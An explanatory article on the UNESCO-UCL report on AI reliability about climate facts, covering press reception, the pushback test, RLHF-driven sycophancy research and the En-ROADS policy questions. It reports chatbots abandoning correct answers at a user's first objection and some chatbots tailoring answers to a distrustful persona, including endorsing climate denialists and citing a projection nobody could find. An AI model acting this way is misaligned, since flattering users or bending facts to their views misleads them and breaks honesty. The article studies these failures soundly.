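# Political reception of the UNESCO-UCL report on AI and climate facts

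## The report, its authors and its presentation at COP31

On 16 November 2026, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and University College London (UCL) presented a report on how reliably artificial intelligence answers questions about climate change. They presented it in Antalya, Türkiye, at COP31, the 31st conference of the countries that belong to the UN's climate convention. The researchers had asked dozens of AI systems questions about climate change. Most answers to textbook-style questions were right, but the systems often dropped a right answer as soon as the user disagreed.

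Two news outlets reported this in opposite ways on the same day. Euronews published *Can you trust AI on climate?* (2026) just before 3 p.m. Central European Time, warning that "chatbots cave when users push back" and give up the truth to keep them happy. About two hours later Breitbart, a right-wing American news site, reported that the UN was complaining about challenges to "climate dogma".

Which version is more accurate depends on what the chatbots stopped saying. A chatbot that stops affirming a well-measured fact about the atmosphere has failed at something fairly simple. But reasonable people disagree about coal taxes, so a chatbot may just be polite when it stops recommending one to a user who dislikes them. A reader therefore needs to know who ran the tests, what they asked, why a chatbot would change its answer, and which answers can be right or wrong.

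### Who made it

The report is titled *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* and subtitled "Why it seeks to please the user, and fails on complex reasoning and multilingualism". Poosuwan (2026) gives both the title and subtitle in English in a Thai-language article for the news site ThaiPublica. Other outlets shortened or changed the title. For example, Das (2026) gives it as *Can we trust AI on climate information?* in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*. This section and those that follow describe the report's contents as reported by UN News (the UN's own news service) and the press.

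Leona Verdadero is the report's lead author at UNESCO, and Maria Perez-Ortiz, of UCL's computer science department, is its senior author. Accounts differ slightly on how the two institutions divided the work. The UN News story, reprinted by Global Issues as *AI gets climate science right* (2026), describes the report as "co-authored by the UN". Heath (2026) writes in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that UCL researchers led the study and UNESCO published it. Das adds that UNESCO worked with the UNESCO Chair in Artificial Intelligence at UCL, which is a university programme despite its name. Poosuwan credits the UCL researchers with the tests in which users disagreed. "The UN" therefore describes the report's publisher more accurately than the people who ran the experiments.

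Poosuwan describes the report as a warning to policymakers and researchers who might want to use AI to draw up climate policy. Verdadero said AI could help teachers, journalists and policymakers explain climate science, but told UN News that people should treat it as one source among several, check facts, and put more trust in scientists. The report also calls on technology companies to invest in local datasets and in languages that their systems handle badly. It is part of UNESCO's contribution to a UN initiative on the integrity of climate information.

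*UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (Kitson, 2026) quotes Verdadero as wanting to be able to rely on AI as "a gatekeeper of the established facts". A reader who already suspects the UN of policing opinion could easily take "gatekeeper" to mean that AI should decide which views get through. Poosuwan's Thai version uses a word closer to "guardian", which fits the rest of the statement better, since Verdadero goes on to complain that the systems deny facts too readily when a user wants them to.

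### What the researchers tested

The report brings together several tests of different sizes. Each needs an answer key, meaning the list of answers that the test counts as right, and accuracy is the share of questions that a system answers as the key says. The main components are these:

| Part of the study | Size | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | up to 33 | The largest number of systems in any one test |
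| Datasets | nine | Collections of climate and environmental material, two of them built for the study |
| Languages | 13 | A comparison across languages, using five of the models |
| Policy questions | 656 | The effects of climate measures, with a key from the policy simulator En-ROADS |
| Pushback test | 15 models | Researchers disputed answers that the models had got right |

The words "up to" appear in the first row because the number of systems varied by test. A figure quoted in the press may therefore describe five, 15 or 33 systems. Kitson's article shows how easily these numbers can be confused. Its headline is about models that abandon climate science when challenged, and the line beneath it mentions research involving 33 large language models, but the researchers challenged only 15. That is still a respectable number for this kind of experiment, and all 15 gave way at some point.

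### How a language model learns, and why it might agree with its user

A large language model, or model, is an AI system that is trained on text and writes answers to questions. A chatbot is a product built on one. Quanta Magazine (2025) outlines how training begins. The model receives a fragment of a sentence with the last word hidden and predicts that word. Given "the gas that contributes most to global warming is carbon", a model early in training might predict almost any word. After each wrong prediction, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word more likely next time. The largest models repeat this over nearly all the text available on the internet. By the end, a model can plausibly continue almost any passage, one word at a time, and its answer to a question is one such continuation.

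This explains some of the researchers' findings without reference to politics. A model completes the sentence with "dioxide" because the text it learned from overwhelmingly does. Models have less to learn from in languages with less text or worse text. According to Kitson, multilingual models do not necessarily reason in one language and then translate, so their accuracy in Urdu or Swahili depends on the training text in those languages. Verdadero told UN News that the models often "sound really authoritative", and they can sound that way even when they are wrong.

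A model may also give the right answer and then take it back. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Suppose someone asks which gas is driving current warming, is told that it is carbon dioxide, and replies that this doesn't sound right. A sycophantic model apologises and finds merit in the objection, though the user has offered no evidence. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, lists several forms of sycophancy, including agreeing with a false assertion, confirming a mistaken calculation, and echoing the user's ideology on a contestable point. The last differs from the others because it may not involve a mistake.

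The usual explanation is a later stage of training, in which developers turn a text-predictor into a helpful assistant. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many of these choices to train a second system, the reward model, to predict which answer people would pick. They then adjust the language model so that it writes more of the answers that the reward model scores highly. The method does not require anyone to check whether an answer is true. People who know a subject will often prefer the true answer, but the language model is still trained on their approval. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) treats this as the central problem, since models learn to optimise for approval, which can differ from truth and even from helpfulness.

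Training on human approval could in principle teach a model to stand firm when a user objects, depending on which answers the human judges preferred. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that agreement with the user grows when agreeable answers are over-represented among the answers that earn high rewards. In an invented example, a model has given a right answer, the user objects, and the model would back down in 30 out of 100 possible replies. If it backs down in 12 of the 20 replies that the reward model scores highest, then backing down makes up 60 per cent of the best-scored replies but only 30 per cent of all replies, and training the model towards high scores will make it back down more often. If it backs down in only four of the 20, the same training will make it firmer.

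*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of preference data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In those data, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both the human judges and the systems trained to imitate them sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. According to Poosuwan, the UNESCO-UCL report gives much the same explanation, that people tend to like exchanges that are polite, affirming and free of conflict, and that training passes this preference on to the models.

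Human approval is a well-supported cause of sycophancy, but probably not the only one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* also mentions a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues that found sycophancy in models which had been through only the first stage of training, the guessing game. That would make sense if people often agree with one another online. But a writer known as nostalgebraist looked for the same effect in OpenAI's models at that stage and did not find it. Researchers have not settled how much sycophancy exists before models are trained on human approval.

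Euronews put Verdadero's phrase "design flaw" in the headline on its own page. If the research is right, the flaw is a by-product of trying to build assistants that people find helpful, because the measure of helpfulness developers used also rewards agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* notes that the behaviour often gets stronger in the stage of training meant to make models better behaved. "Design" is accurate in that the problem follows from how companies train their models. Nothing in this research suggests that a company wanted its chatbot to doubt climate science, and the same mechanism would lead a model to agree with a user who exaggerated the dangers of warming.

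A model should change its answer when a challenge corrects a mistake. Some researchers therefore distinguish progressive sycophancy, where giving way moves the model to a right answer, from regressive sycophancy, where it moves the model to a wrong one. The UNESCO-UCL researchers disputed only answers that the models had got right, so their pushback test could detect only regressive sycophancy. A model that never changed its answers would have done perfectly, because the test did not measure how often models would accept corrections they needed.

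### Findings, projections and judgements

Much of the dispute over what counts as a right answer comes from confusing three kinds of claim.

A settled finding is a claim about the climate for which the evidence leaves experts no reasonable doubt. One example is that carbon dioxide is the main driver of current warming. Many people dispute this in public, but it is still settled because the standard is the evidence and experts' judgement of it. UN News gave denial of this finding as its example of a false claim that some models ended up endorsing.

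Researchers use a simulator to compute a model projection, which is a claim about what would happen under stated assumptions. The "model" is the simulator, a mathematical representation of the climate and the economy, not a language model. One example is the claim that a tax on coal would lower warming by 2100, which nobody can observe today. The result depends on assumptions about, for example, how fast power companies can replace coal and with what. Someone who disputes the projection may be ignoring the evidence, or may have a defensible objection to one of the assumptions.

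A policy judgement is a claim about what ought to be done, such as that governments should adopt a coal tax, and it depends on values as well as facts. Two people can disagree about the tax without either getting a fact wrong. One might accept that carbon dioxide drives warming and that the tax would reduce it, but oppose the tax because of what it would do to mining towns or household bills. The other might think the tax would have little effect on warming but favour it for the sake of cleaner air.

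Perez-Ortiz made a similar distinction in the statement that Kitson quotes, urging care when people stop asking AI about the state of climate knowledge and start asking it which action to take. The 656 policy questions are hard to place on either side of that distinction. They are about what a measure would do, so they concern projections, but people mostly want the answers in order to decide whether to adopt the measure. In the headline on its page, Euronews asked whether AI can be trusted "to guide climate policy", which covers all three kinds of claim. "Dogma" means a belief that people hold whatever the evidence. It would be a strange word for the finding about carbon dioxide, but less strange for a policy judgement that somebody had passed off as science.

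Sycophancy can affect a model's answers on settled findings, projections and policy judgements. When a model abandons a settled finding, the evidence shows that it is wrong. When it abandons a projection, it departs from the simulator's output, but whether the user had a point depends on the assumptions. Policy judgements have no single correct answer to check against, but a researcher can still detect a model agreeing with each side in turn. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites an experiment of that kind on 11 models, about moral conflicts rather than climate. The models affirmed whichever side the user took in 48 per cent of cases.

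## How the models were tested on climate facts and under disagreement

### Accuracy when nobody disagrees

The researchers first measured how well the models answered neutral questions, before anyone argued with them. UN News gives these results in the text that Global Issues reprinted:

| Test | Models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook-style climate questions | the best models | 88 to 96% |
| Judging whether evidence supports or contradicts a claim | the strongest models | 71 to 77% |
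| Questions in English | average of five models | 88.6% |
| Questions in Hindi and in Bengali | average of five models | 83.6% |
| Questions in Urdu | average of five models | 81.4% |
| Questions in Swahili | average of five models | 78.3% |

Results in Spanish, French and Portuguese were close to those in English.

The first row describes the best models, not typical ones, and Heath notes that the score varied from test to test. Heath also reports that climate scientists judged the models' longer, open-ended explanations comparable to PhD-level work. The models therefore started from a high level on established climate science.

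Judging evidence is harder, because a model has to work out how a piece of evidence bears on a scientific claim and can't rely on having met the answer in training. Poosuwan says even the best systems averaged 75 per cent. UN News does not report how many options the models had. Guessing would be right half the time if the options were "supports" and "contradicts", and a third of the time if there were also a third option such as "neither". Either way, the models did much better than guessing, whereas they barely beat it on questions about combined climate policies. But someone who pastes in a new study and asks whether it undermines an established claim would still get a wrong answer about one time in four.

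The models gave nearly twice as many wrong answers in Swahili as in English, about 22 per hundred questions compared with about 11, a gap of 10.3 percentage points. These figures are averages over five models, so one very weak model could account for much of the gap. InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026), a Ukrainian account, adds that the models could give contradictory explanations of the same scientific topic in different languages.

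### The pushback test, step by step

In the pushback test, the researchers disputed the 15 models' correct answers with increasing force. At first they simply disagreed. Verdadero's example is "I actually don't think that is right." They then claimed expertise, and finally presented plausible but fabricated evidence.

This example is made up, but it follows the order the researchers used. A model answers that carbon dioxide is the main driver of current warming, and the user says that this seems wrong. If the model keeps to its answer, the user claims to be a climatologist and disagrees again. If the model still doesn't change it, the user describes an invented study that attributes the warming to the sun.

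The models' accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under this pressure. All 15 changed some of their answers, and roughly eight in ten of those changes came at the first sign of disagreement.

### What "eight in ten" counts

For example, if the fall is 33 points, the middle of the range, then out of 100 right answers, 67 survive everything the researchers tried. About 26 of the other 33, or eight in ten, change at the first disagreement, when the model faces only a bare objection. The remaining seven or so change later, after the claim of expertise or the fabricated evidence.

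EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026) has the clearest wording of the "eight in ten" figure. It reports that when a model eventually changed a correct answer, it did so after a single objection in about four out of five cases. Das likewise writes of eight in ten "concessions". Other readings don't fit the rest of the results. If 80 per cent of all right answers had flipped at the first objection, accuracy would have fallen by about 80 points. If the phrase referred to models, as it does in Kitson, three of the 15 would have held firm, but UN News reports that every one gave way. Verdadero's explanation to UN News was looser. She spoke of "eight out of 10 of these cases, when a user pushes back", which a listener could take to mean eight in ten of all challenges.

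"Every model gave way" means only that each of the 15 models abandoned some correct answers. It would be true whether a model abandoned three in a hundred of them or sixty.

It is unclear from the published accounts whether the researchers measured the fall in accuracy against all questions or only those the models first answered correctly. If they counted only the questions first answered correctly, a fall of 33 points means that the models lost 33 per cent of their right answers. If they counted all questions, and the models began with 90 right out of 100, the same fall leaves 57 right, a loss of 37 per cent of the right answers. The difference is too small to change the overall finding.

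It is also unclear what varied between 31 and 35. EconoTimes gives the range as "across the 15 models", which could mean that the models that gave way most and least often were only four points apart, but that would be surprising. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) reports 32,270 challenges in which users made false assertions to models that answer questions about images. After subtracting the changes that happened without any assertion, the rate at which those models gave way ranged from about 6 to 73 percentage points. It seems more likely that 31 and 35 are averages over all 15 models on different sets of questions. In that case, some of the 15 may have given way much less often than others, and these figures don't show how any particular chatbot did.

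### When changing an answer is reasonable

People are often sensible to change their minds after hearing from an expert or reading a new study. A model can't check whether a user is a climatologist, and the study the user describes might have appeared after the model's training ended. So perhaps some of the models that changed their answers were responding as a careful person would.

This objection is partly right about the later steps of the test, but in the worked example those steps account for only about seven of the 33 changed answers. The other 26 or so changed after the user disagreed without giving a reason or claiming to know anything.

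Disagreement without a supporting argument may still be slight evidence that an answer is wrong, since people probably object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as moving further towards a user's belief than the evidence justifies, and uses Bayes' rule as an idealised standard for how far a belief should move. The rule multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a number that reflects how informative the new evidence is.

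Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model is right on nine out of ten questions of some kind, so the odds in favour of its answer are 9 to 1. If users are three times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one, an objection cuts the odds to 9 to 3, or a 75 per cent chance that the answer is right. The model should become less confident but keep its answer. If the user is an expert who is ten times as likely to object to a wrong answer, the odds become 9 to 10, and switching is just about reasonable.

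For a settled finding, the starting odds are much higher. If they are 999 to 1, the same expert's objection leaves the answer about 99 per cent likely to be right. A model that drops the finding about carbon dioxide because a stranger claims expertise has therefore given the objection far too much weight. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* cautions that nobody knows these quantities exactly in a real conversation, and that models' answers often depart from Bayes' rule.

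*Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges with no content made models abandon correct answers but did not lead them to repair incorrect ones. This suggests that the objections were not prompting models to check their work, which should also have helped them fix wrong answers. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that merely asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 per cent of answers. When users asserted something false, models reversed between 13 and 27.5 per cent of the judgements they had first got right. The top of that range is close to the quarter or so of climate answers that models abandoned at the first disagreement.

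To tell justified revision from capitulation, researchers have to check whether the answer the model agreed with is correct. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) illustrates this with arithmetic. If the model agrees with a user who believes that 18 minus 12 is 6, the agreement is genuine, but if the user believes that it is 5, the agreement is sycophantic.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, also considered whether a model had good reason to change its answer. They tested four small models that anyone can download. If a model answered correctly, the user proposed a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. If it answered wrongly, it received a reference note with relevant evidence. A good model would keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

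Most of the models did badly at keeping right answers under pressure, at correcting wrong ones when given evidence, or at both. On average across four datasets, Llama 3.1 gave up 70.5 per cent of its right answers under pressure without evidence, but corrected only 60.7 per cent of its wrong ones when given a note containing the evidence. When the user presented the same note as their own view, it corrected fewer, 53.9 per cent. Qwen3 gave up far fewer of its right answers under pressure, 17.1 per cent, and corrected 53.7 per cent of its wrong ones with the note.

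Ma and colleagues then tried to train the models to be less sycophantic, but this often damaged their ability to learn from evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, for example, training reduced Llama 3.1's likelihood of yielding to pressure by 32.9 percentage points, but also reduced its likelihood of accepting a valid correction by around 50 points. Training for both goals at once helped, but did not remove the problem. The leading chatbots are far larger than these models, so the exact figures probably don't apply to them. Still, a company that responded to the UNESCO-UCL findings by training its chatbot never to back down could end up with one that ignores users who are right.

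*Geometric Parrots* found such a contrast between two recent commercial models. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave way to false assertions less often than any other model in the study, but it also accepted corrections least often. Grok 4.6 gave way about as rarely and accepted corrections much more often. The UNESCO-UCL pushback test disputed only correct answers, so it would have scored the two models about equally.

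Another approach changes what the model does during the conversation rather than how it is trained. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) has the model write down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's reply. The model can then compare the user's objection with reasons it recorded before the user's views could influence them. For example, a climate chatbot that had noted why scientists attribute warming to carbon dioxide could return to those reasons when a user replied, "I don't think that is right".

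### Answers that depend on who is asking

A chatbot that knows something about the user can also adapt its answer before the user disagrees. *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025) describes a test of this at the time of COP30, that year's climate conference. The test was run by Global Witness, a campaigning organisation that investigates climate and human rights abuses. It had earlier tested whether chatbots acknowledged the role of fossil fuel companies in the climate crisis.

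For the COP30 test, the investigators used new accounts on ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. They introduced themselves as one of two invented people. The first disliked scientists, thought Covid-19 wasn't real and vaccines were dangerous, and preferred to get information from online influencers. The second held the opposite views and trusted institutions and mainstream media. Neither introduction mentioned the climate. The investigators then asked each chatbot the same seven questions in the same order, including whom they could trust to tell the truth about climate.

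Meta AI gave both users much the same answers. Grok recommended climate scientists and journalists to the second user, but gave the first "a solid line-up of climate truth-tellers" that included people known for repeating errors about climate science. Its answers to the first user also included the claim that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organisation had projected a 15 per cent calorie shortfall by 2030 under net zero policies. Global Witness could not find this projection.

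ChatGPT fell in between. It told the distrustful user that scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. It then listed some climate sceptics alongside climate scientists, and warned that other scientists dispute many of the sceptics' claims. The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025), a news report on the same test, places ChatGPT "close behind" Grok in how differently it treated the two users. That understates the difference between the two models, because ChatGPT still stated the scientific consensus, while Grok endorsed critics of it.

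ChatGPT slipped on one point by listing "is the sky getting warmer" among the questions in the background of the conference, as if the answer were still open. This is false balance, which means presenting a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as equals. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that false balance weakens the public's sense of how far scientists agree, and that no research had systematically measured, across many models, whether they use it specifically with sceptical users.

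The Global Witness test is suggestive, but it can't fill that gap. It covered three chatbots and seven questions, and Global Witness reports no repeat runs, although a chatbot's answer to the same question can vary. Several of the questions had no single right answer, such as whether the user should worry more about the climate or the economy, and whether to support the presence of oil and gas companies at COP30. A chatbot that takes a user's interests into account on such questions may just be helpful, whereas one that invents a UN projection is making a false claim regardless of who is asking.

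Together with the pushback test, these results suggest that users can get worse climate information by arguing with a correct answer or by revealing beliefs that the chatbot then tailors its answer to. The second is harder for users to notice because they may never see the answer someone else would have got.

### Which models, and whether newer ones do better

UN News, EconoTimes and InternetUA do not name the 15 models in the pushback test or give their versions. This seriously limits how readers can apply the results, because companies release new models every few months and versions can differ a great deal in how easily they give way when users disagree.

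In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) did name the model versions they tested, and they found that models gave in far less on facts. They tested eight models from eight developers, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.3. Each conversation began with a neutral question, and the user then pushed a wrong answer three times, more directly each time. On facts that a model could check with a single lookup, such as common ones about science and civics, the models had adopted the user's wrong answer by the end of the conversation in only 1.3 per cent of cases.

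The UNESCO-UCL pushback test's figure of about 26 in a hundred after one objection is some twenty times higher than Yang and colleagues' figure. Fabricated evidence can't explain the gap, since users in the UNESCO-UCL test had not yet offered any. Newer or better models may explain part of it, as may the marking. Yang and colleagues counted a concession only when the model's last reply endorsed the specific wrong answer the user was pushing. The UNESCO-UCL researchers measured a fall in accuracy, which could also include answers that became vague or wrong in another way.

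The difficulty of the questions could matter even more. On hard logic puzzles, the models in the study by Yang and colleagues adopted the wrong answer in 29.7 per cent of conversations, much closer to the climate result. Most of those concessions came from models that couldn't reliably solve the puzzle. Models gave in 35.5 per cent of the time on puzzles they couldn't solve and 3.5 per cent of the time on puzzles they could. Yang and colleagues call the first deference and the second a flip.

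Some of the right answers in the climate test may likewise have been lucky guesses. On a test with two options per question, a model could score 75 per cent by answering half of the questions reliably and guessing the rest, and a third of its right answers would then be luck. Giving up a lucky guess when challenged would still be deference, but it would be less worrying than giving up an answer that was not a guess. Luck can explain much less on textbook questions, where the best models scored 88 to 96 per cent. UN News does not report how hard the disputed questions were, so it is unclear how many of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses.

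Yang and colleagues also tried each kind of pressure in a separate conversation. Appeals to authority, other fallacies and emotional pleas worked slightly less well than plain repetition. In the UNESCO-UCL test, by contrast, the claims of expertise and the fabricated evidence came after plain disagreement, when the models had probably already given up their least secure answers. The few later concessions therefore don't show that those tactics were weak, but the separate conversations suggest that claiming authority, at least, adds little.

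Giving a model time to reason before it answers seems to help when the user's claim takes work to check. Yang and colleagues reran two of their models at the maximum reasoning setting, and concessions on the hard puzzles fell from 19.2 and 12.5 per cent to zero. Other evidence is more mixed. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that when a user stated a mistaken belief, the share of correct answers fell in five of six combinations of model and reasoning setting, by up to 5.2 percentage points. Doubao's accuracy hardly changed with reasoning switched on, but reasoning did not consistently stop models from moving from a right answer to a wrong one. A plain instruction not to be sycophantic raised the accuracy of another model, Qwen, by up to 7.2 points.

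The best recent models therefore probably stick to simple facts more consistently than the UNESCO-UCL figures suggest. But Yang and colleagues did not test climate questions separately, and many users already have strong views on climate. Repeating the UNESCO-UCL questions on named, current model versions would show how much of the problem remains.

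## How the policy questions were marked

As far as the published accounts show, nobody challenged the models' answers on climate policy. The UN News story on Global Issues describes the pushback test as a separate experiment, and EconoTimes calls user pressure "another weakness". The low policy scores therefore come from the models' first answers, so sycophancy can't explain them.

The 656 policy questions were of two kinds. A single-policy question asks how one measure, such as a coal tax, would change global temperature by 2100. The best result on these was 94.5 per cent, according to InternetUA. A policy-interaction question asks whether two measures together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects. The models averaged 33.8 per cent on these, and random guessing would average 33.3 per cent.

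Governments usually adopt several climate measures at once. Poosuwan explains that policymakers need to know how measures work together before they can design an effective strategy. A ministry that estimates the effects of a coal tax and a wind subsidy separately, then adds them, may promise a larger cut in warming than the two can deliver, because their effects overlap. A chatbot that can't spot the overlap would give poor advice on combining measures.

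### What En-ROADS computes

The answer key for both kinds of question came from En-ROADS (Energy Rapid Overview and Decision-Support), a climate policy simulator that runs in a web browser. Climate Interactive's *En-ROADS Simulator Science* credits the simulator to modellers from the US non-profit Climate Interactive, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the software company Ventana Systems. Users move sliders that represent policies and other assumptions. They can tax coal, subsidise renewable energy, make buildings and vehicles more efficient, slow deforestation or change how fast the world economy grows. The simulator then recalculates the results in 60 milliseconds, using about 21,000 equations.

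*En-ROADS Technical Reference* (Siegel, Campbell and colleagues, last updated in July 2026) describes a "globally aggregated" model of energy, the economy, land use and the climate, meaning that it treats the world as a single unit. A coal tax in En-ROADS applies to all coal worldwide, so the simulator can't compute what would happen if Germany adopted the tax and India did not.

The equations track quantities that build up or run down over time, which modellers call stocks, and the rates at which they change, called flows. The world's coal-fired power stations are a stock that grows as stations are built and shrinks as they are retired. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is another stock. Emissions add to it, and oceans and plants remove some of it. The simulator runs from 1990 to 2100 in roughly 900 steps of about 45 days each. At each step it uses the current stocks to calculate the flows,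 then uses the flows to update the stocks.

In this system, a coal tax makes electricity from coal more expensive, so investors build fewer coal plants and owners run the existing ones less. Other sources fill part of the gap, and people use somewhat less electricity because it costs more. Emissions fall, carbon dioxide builds up more slowly, and the planet warms less. Climate Interactive says 18 linked submodels cover such steps, from the construction and retirement of energy capacity to the expansion of seawater as it warms.

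Climate Interactive's *En-ROADS Technical Reference* states that the simulator's equations represent both physical processes and human decisions, without assuming equilibrium or optimal decision-making. Some other simulators calculate the cheapest way to meet a climate target, as if a well-informed planner ran the world's energy system. In En-ROADS, investors respond to prices with delays and can build plants they later regret. This is arguably more realistic, but someone still had to decide how strongly investors respond and how long the delays last.

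### From temperatures to "more", "less" or "the same"

Each policy-interaction question has a one-word answer, which is worked out from the temperatures the En-ROADS simulator produces in four runs: one with no new measure, one with each measure alone, and one with both. The numbers below are invented.

| Run | Warming by 2100 | Warming avoided |
|---|---|---|
| No new measure | 3.28°C | none |
| Measure A alone | 3.08°C | 0.20°C |
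| Measure B alone | 3.18°C | 0.10°C |
| A and B together | 3.03°C | 0.25°C |

The separate effects add up to 0.30°C, but the two measures together avoid only 0.25°C, so the right answer is "less". Suppose A is a coal tax and B is a subsidy for wind power. Both displace coal, and some coal plants would close under either measure, so adding the separate effects counts those plants twice.

This kind of overlap is common. If one measure removes 30 per cent of emissions and another removes 20 per cent of what is left, together they remove 44 per cent rather than 50, because 56 per cent remains (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56).

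Some pairs of policies reinforce each other instead. Electric cars do little for the climate if their electricity comes from coal, and clean power doesn't cut emissions from petrol cars. If electric cars alone avoided 0.05°C and clean power alone avoided 0.20°C, the two together might avoid 0.30°C. That is more than their sum of 0.25°C, so the right answer would be "more".

The answer "the same" is awkward to mark because a simulator that computes temperatures to many decimal places will almost never produce exactly equal numbers. The combined effect of two unrelated measures, such as a coal tax and a programme to cut methane from rice fields, should be close to the sum of their separate effects, but the physics alone creates a small difference. A cut in carbon dioxide has a slightly larger effect when there is less of the gas in the air, while changes in how much carbon the oceans and forests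 absorb have the opposite influence. Researchers therefore have to choose a margin within which they count two results as equal.

The choice of margin can change the right answer. Rounding each temperature in the table above to the nearest tenth of a degree gives 3.3, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.0. The measures would then avoid 0.2°C and 0.1°C separately and 0.3°C together, which makes the answer "the same". With a narrow margin, hardly any question would have that answer, while with a wide one, most questions about small measures could. UN News, InternetUA and EconoTimes do not report what margin the researchers used.

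### The best score and the average score

InternetUA reports that the best results on single measures reached 94.5 per cent, but average accuracy on pairs of measures fell to 33.8 per cent. The first figure is the best performance and the second is an average across all the models, so the gap of about 61 percentage points doesn't measure how much harder the second task was.

A fair comparison would use averages for both tasks or the best results for both, but UN News, InternetUA and EconoTimes give neither the average on single-policy questions nor the best score on policy-interaction questions. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain. If the models averaged 75 per cent on single policies, for example, it would be about 41 points, which is still very large. Das also reports that the models did relatively well on individual policies and barely better than chance on combinations, so the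 direction of the result is not in doubt.

An average can also hide one model that scored much higher than the rest. If all 33 models in the study took this test, and 32 scored 33 per cent while one scored 60 per cent, the average would be the reported 33.8 per cent. The average therefore doesn't show that no model could do the task, and a government choosing a system would want to know about an exception. It is also possible that every model scored within a point or two of 33.8. It is unclear from the accounts which is closer to the truth.

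The score of 94.5 per cent on the single-policy questions may not reflect any knowledge of how energy markets work. The questions probably asked only whether a measure would raise or lower warming, though InternetUA does not specify this. Most measures that people call climate policies lower warming, or are at least meant to. If the questions did take that form, a model that always answered "lower" would get nearly all of them right, unless the researchers had included plenty of measures that do the opposite, such as subsidies for coal.

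Training probably also favours single measures. Many articles state that taxing coal would reduce emissions, so a model can learn this from text. Far fewer cover whether a coal tax and a building standard together would cut emissions by less than the sum of their separate effects. Verdadero drew a similar contrast when she told reporters that recalling facts is different from providing "reliable policy analysis". The scores are consistent with the training explanation but don't prove it.

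### What a score of one in three means

UN News describes the 33.8 per cent average as "no better than random guessing", which is a fair description of the score. Guessing would average 33.3 per cent. The accounts do not give the number of questions, out of 656, that were about pairs of measures, but if half were, the half-point difference would amount to fewer than two questions out of 328. Someone guessing at random on a test of that length would often score two or three percentage points above or below a third.

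This does not mean that the models were guessing. Choosing at random among three options scores a third on average whatever the answer key, but the score from other ways of answering depends on how often each option is right. The table compares two invented keys. In the balanced key, each answer is right a third of the time. In the skewed key, "less" is right for 70 per cent of the questions, "the same" for 20 per cent and "more" for 10 per cent.

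| Way of answering | Score with the balanced key | Score with the skewed key |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Always "less" | 33.3% | 70% |
| Always "the same" | 33.3% | 20% |
| Always "more" | 33.3% | 10% |

With a balanced key, a model that gave the same answer every time would score as well as one that guessed. For example, a model might have picked up from its training text the mistaken rule that climate policies reinforce each other, and so answer "more" to every question. Its users would get consistent but useless advice.

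With a skewed key, an average of 33.8 per cent would be much worse than it sounds, because a user could get 70 per cent right by answering "less" every time. The average could also hide some knowledge. Out of 100 questions in the skewed key, a model might correctly label all ten reinforcing pairs, four of the 20 "same" pairs and only 20 of the 70 overlapping pairs, for a score of 34 per cent. Its perfect score on reinforcing pairs would show some knowledge of how policies combine, but it would often label overlapping policies as reinforcing or independent. A developer could probably fix that more easily than complete ignorance.

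The correct answer may have been "less" more often than the other options. Many measures in a tool like En-ROADS cut the same emissions from the same power stations, vehicles and buildings, so randomly chosen pairs would probably overlap more often than they reinforce each other. The researchers may have corrected for this by choosing equal numbers of each kind. UN News, InternetUA and EconoTimes do not report how often each answer was right, and without that information the comparison with 33.3 per cent is weak evidence of what the models understood.

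A count of the three answers in the key, which is missing, would show what a user could score by always giving the most common one. A breakdown of the models' answers to each type of question, also missing, would show whether they were guessing, repeating the same answer or making a consistent mistake. The researchers could also calculate accuracy separately for "more", "less" and "same" questions, then average the three figures so that each type counts equally. Always giving the same answer would then score 33.3 per cent, however many questions of each type there were, which would make the comparison with chance much more useful.

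### How far the key can be trusted

The marking assumes the answer key is correct, but a model whose answers differ from those of En-ROADS might in principle be closer to what would really happen.

The simulator is a good source of answers partly because it gives the same result every time for the same settings, so anyone can repeat a marking decision. Climate Interactive also publishes its equations, parameters and sources, so critics can point to the assumption they reject. The makers say the simulator is meant to help people understand how to achieve climate goals, and readers who don't share those goals may be suspicious. But the makers' goals don't by themselves make an estimate of warming wrong, and the equations can compute the effect of a coal subsidy as readily as that of a coal tax.

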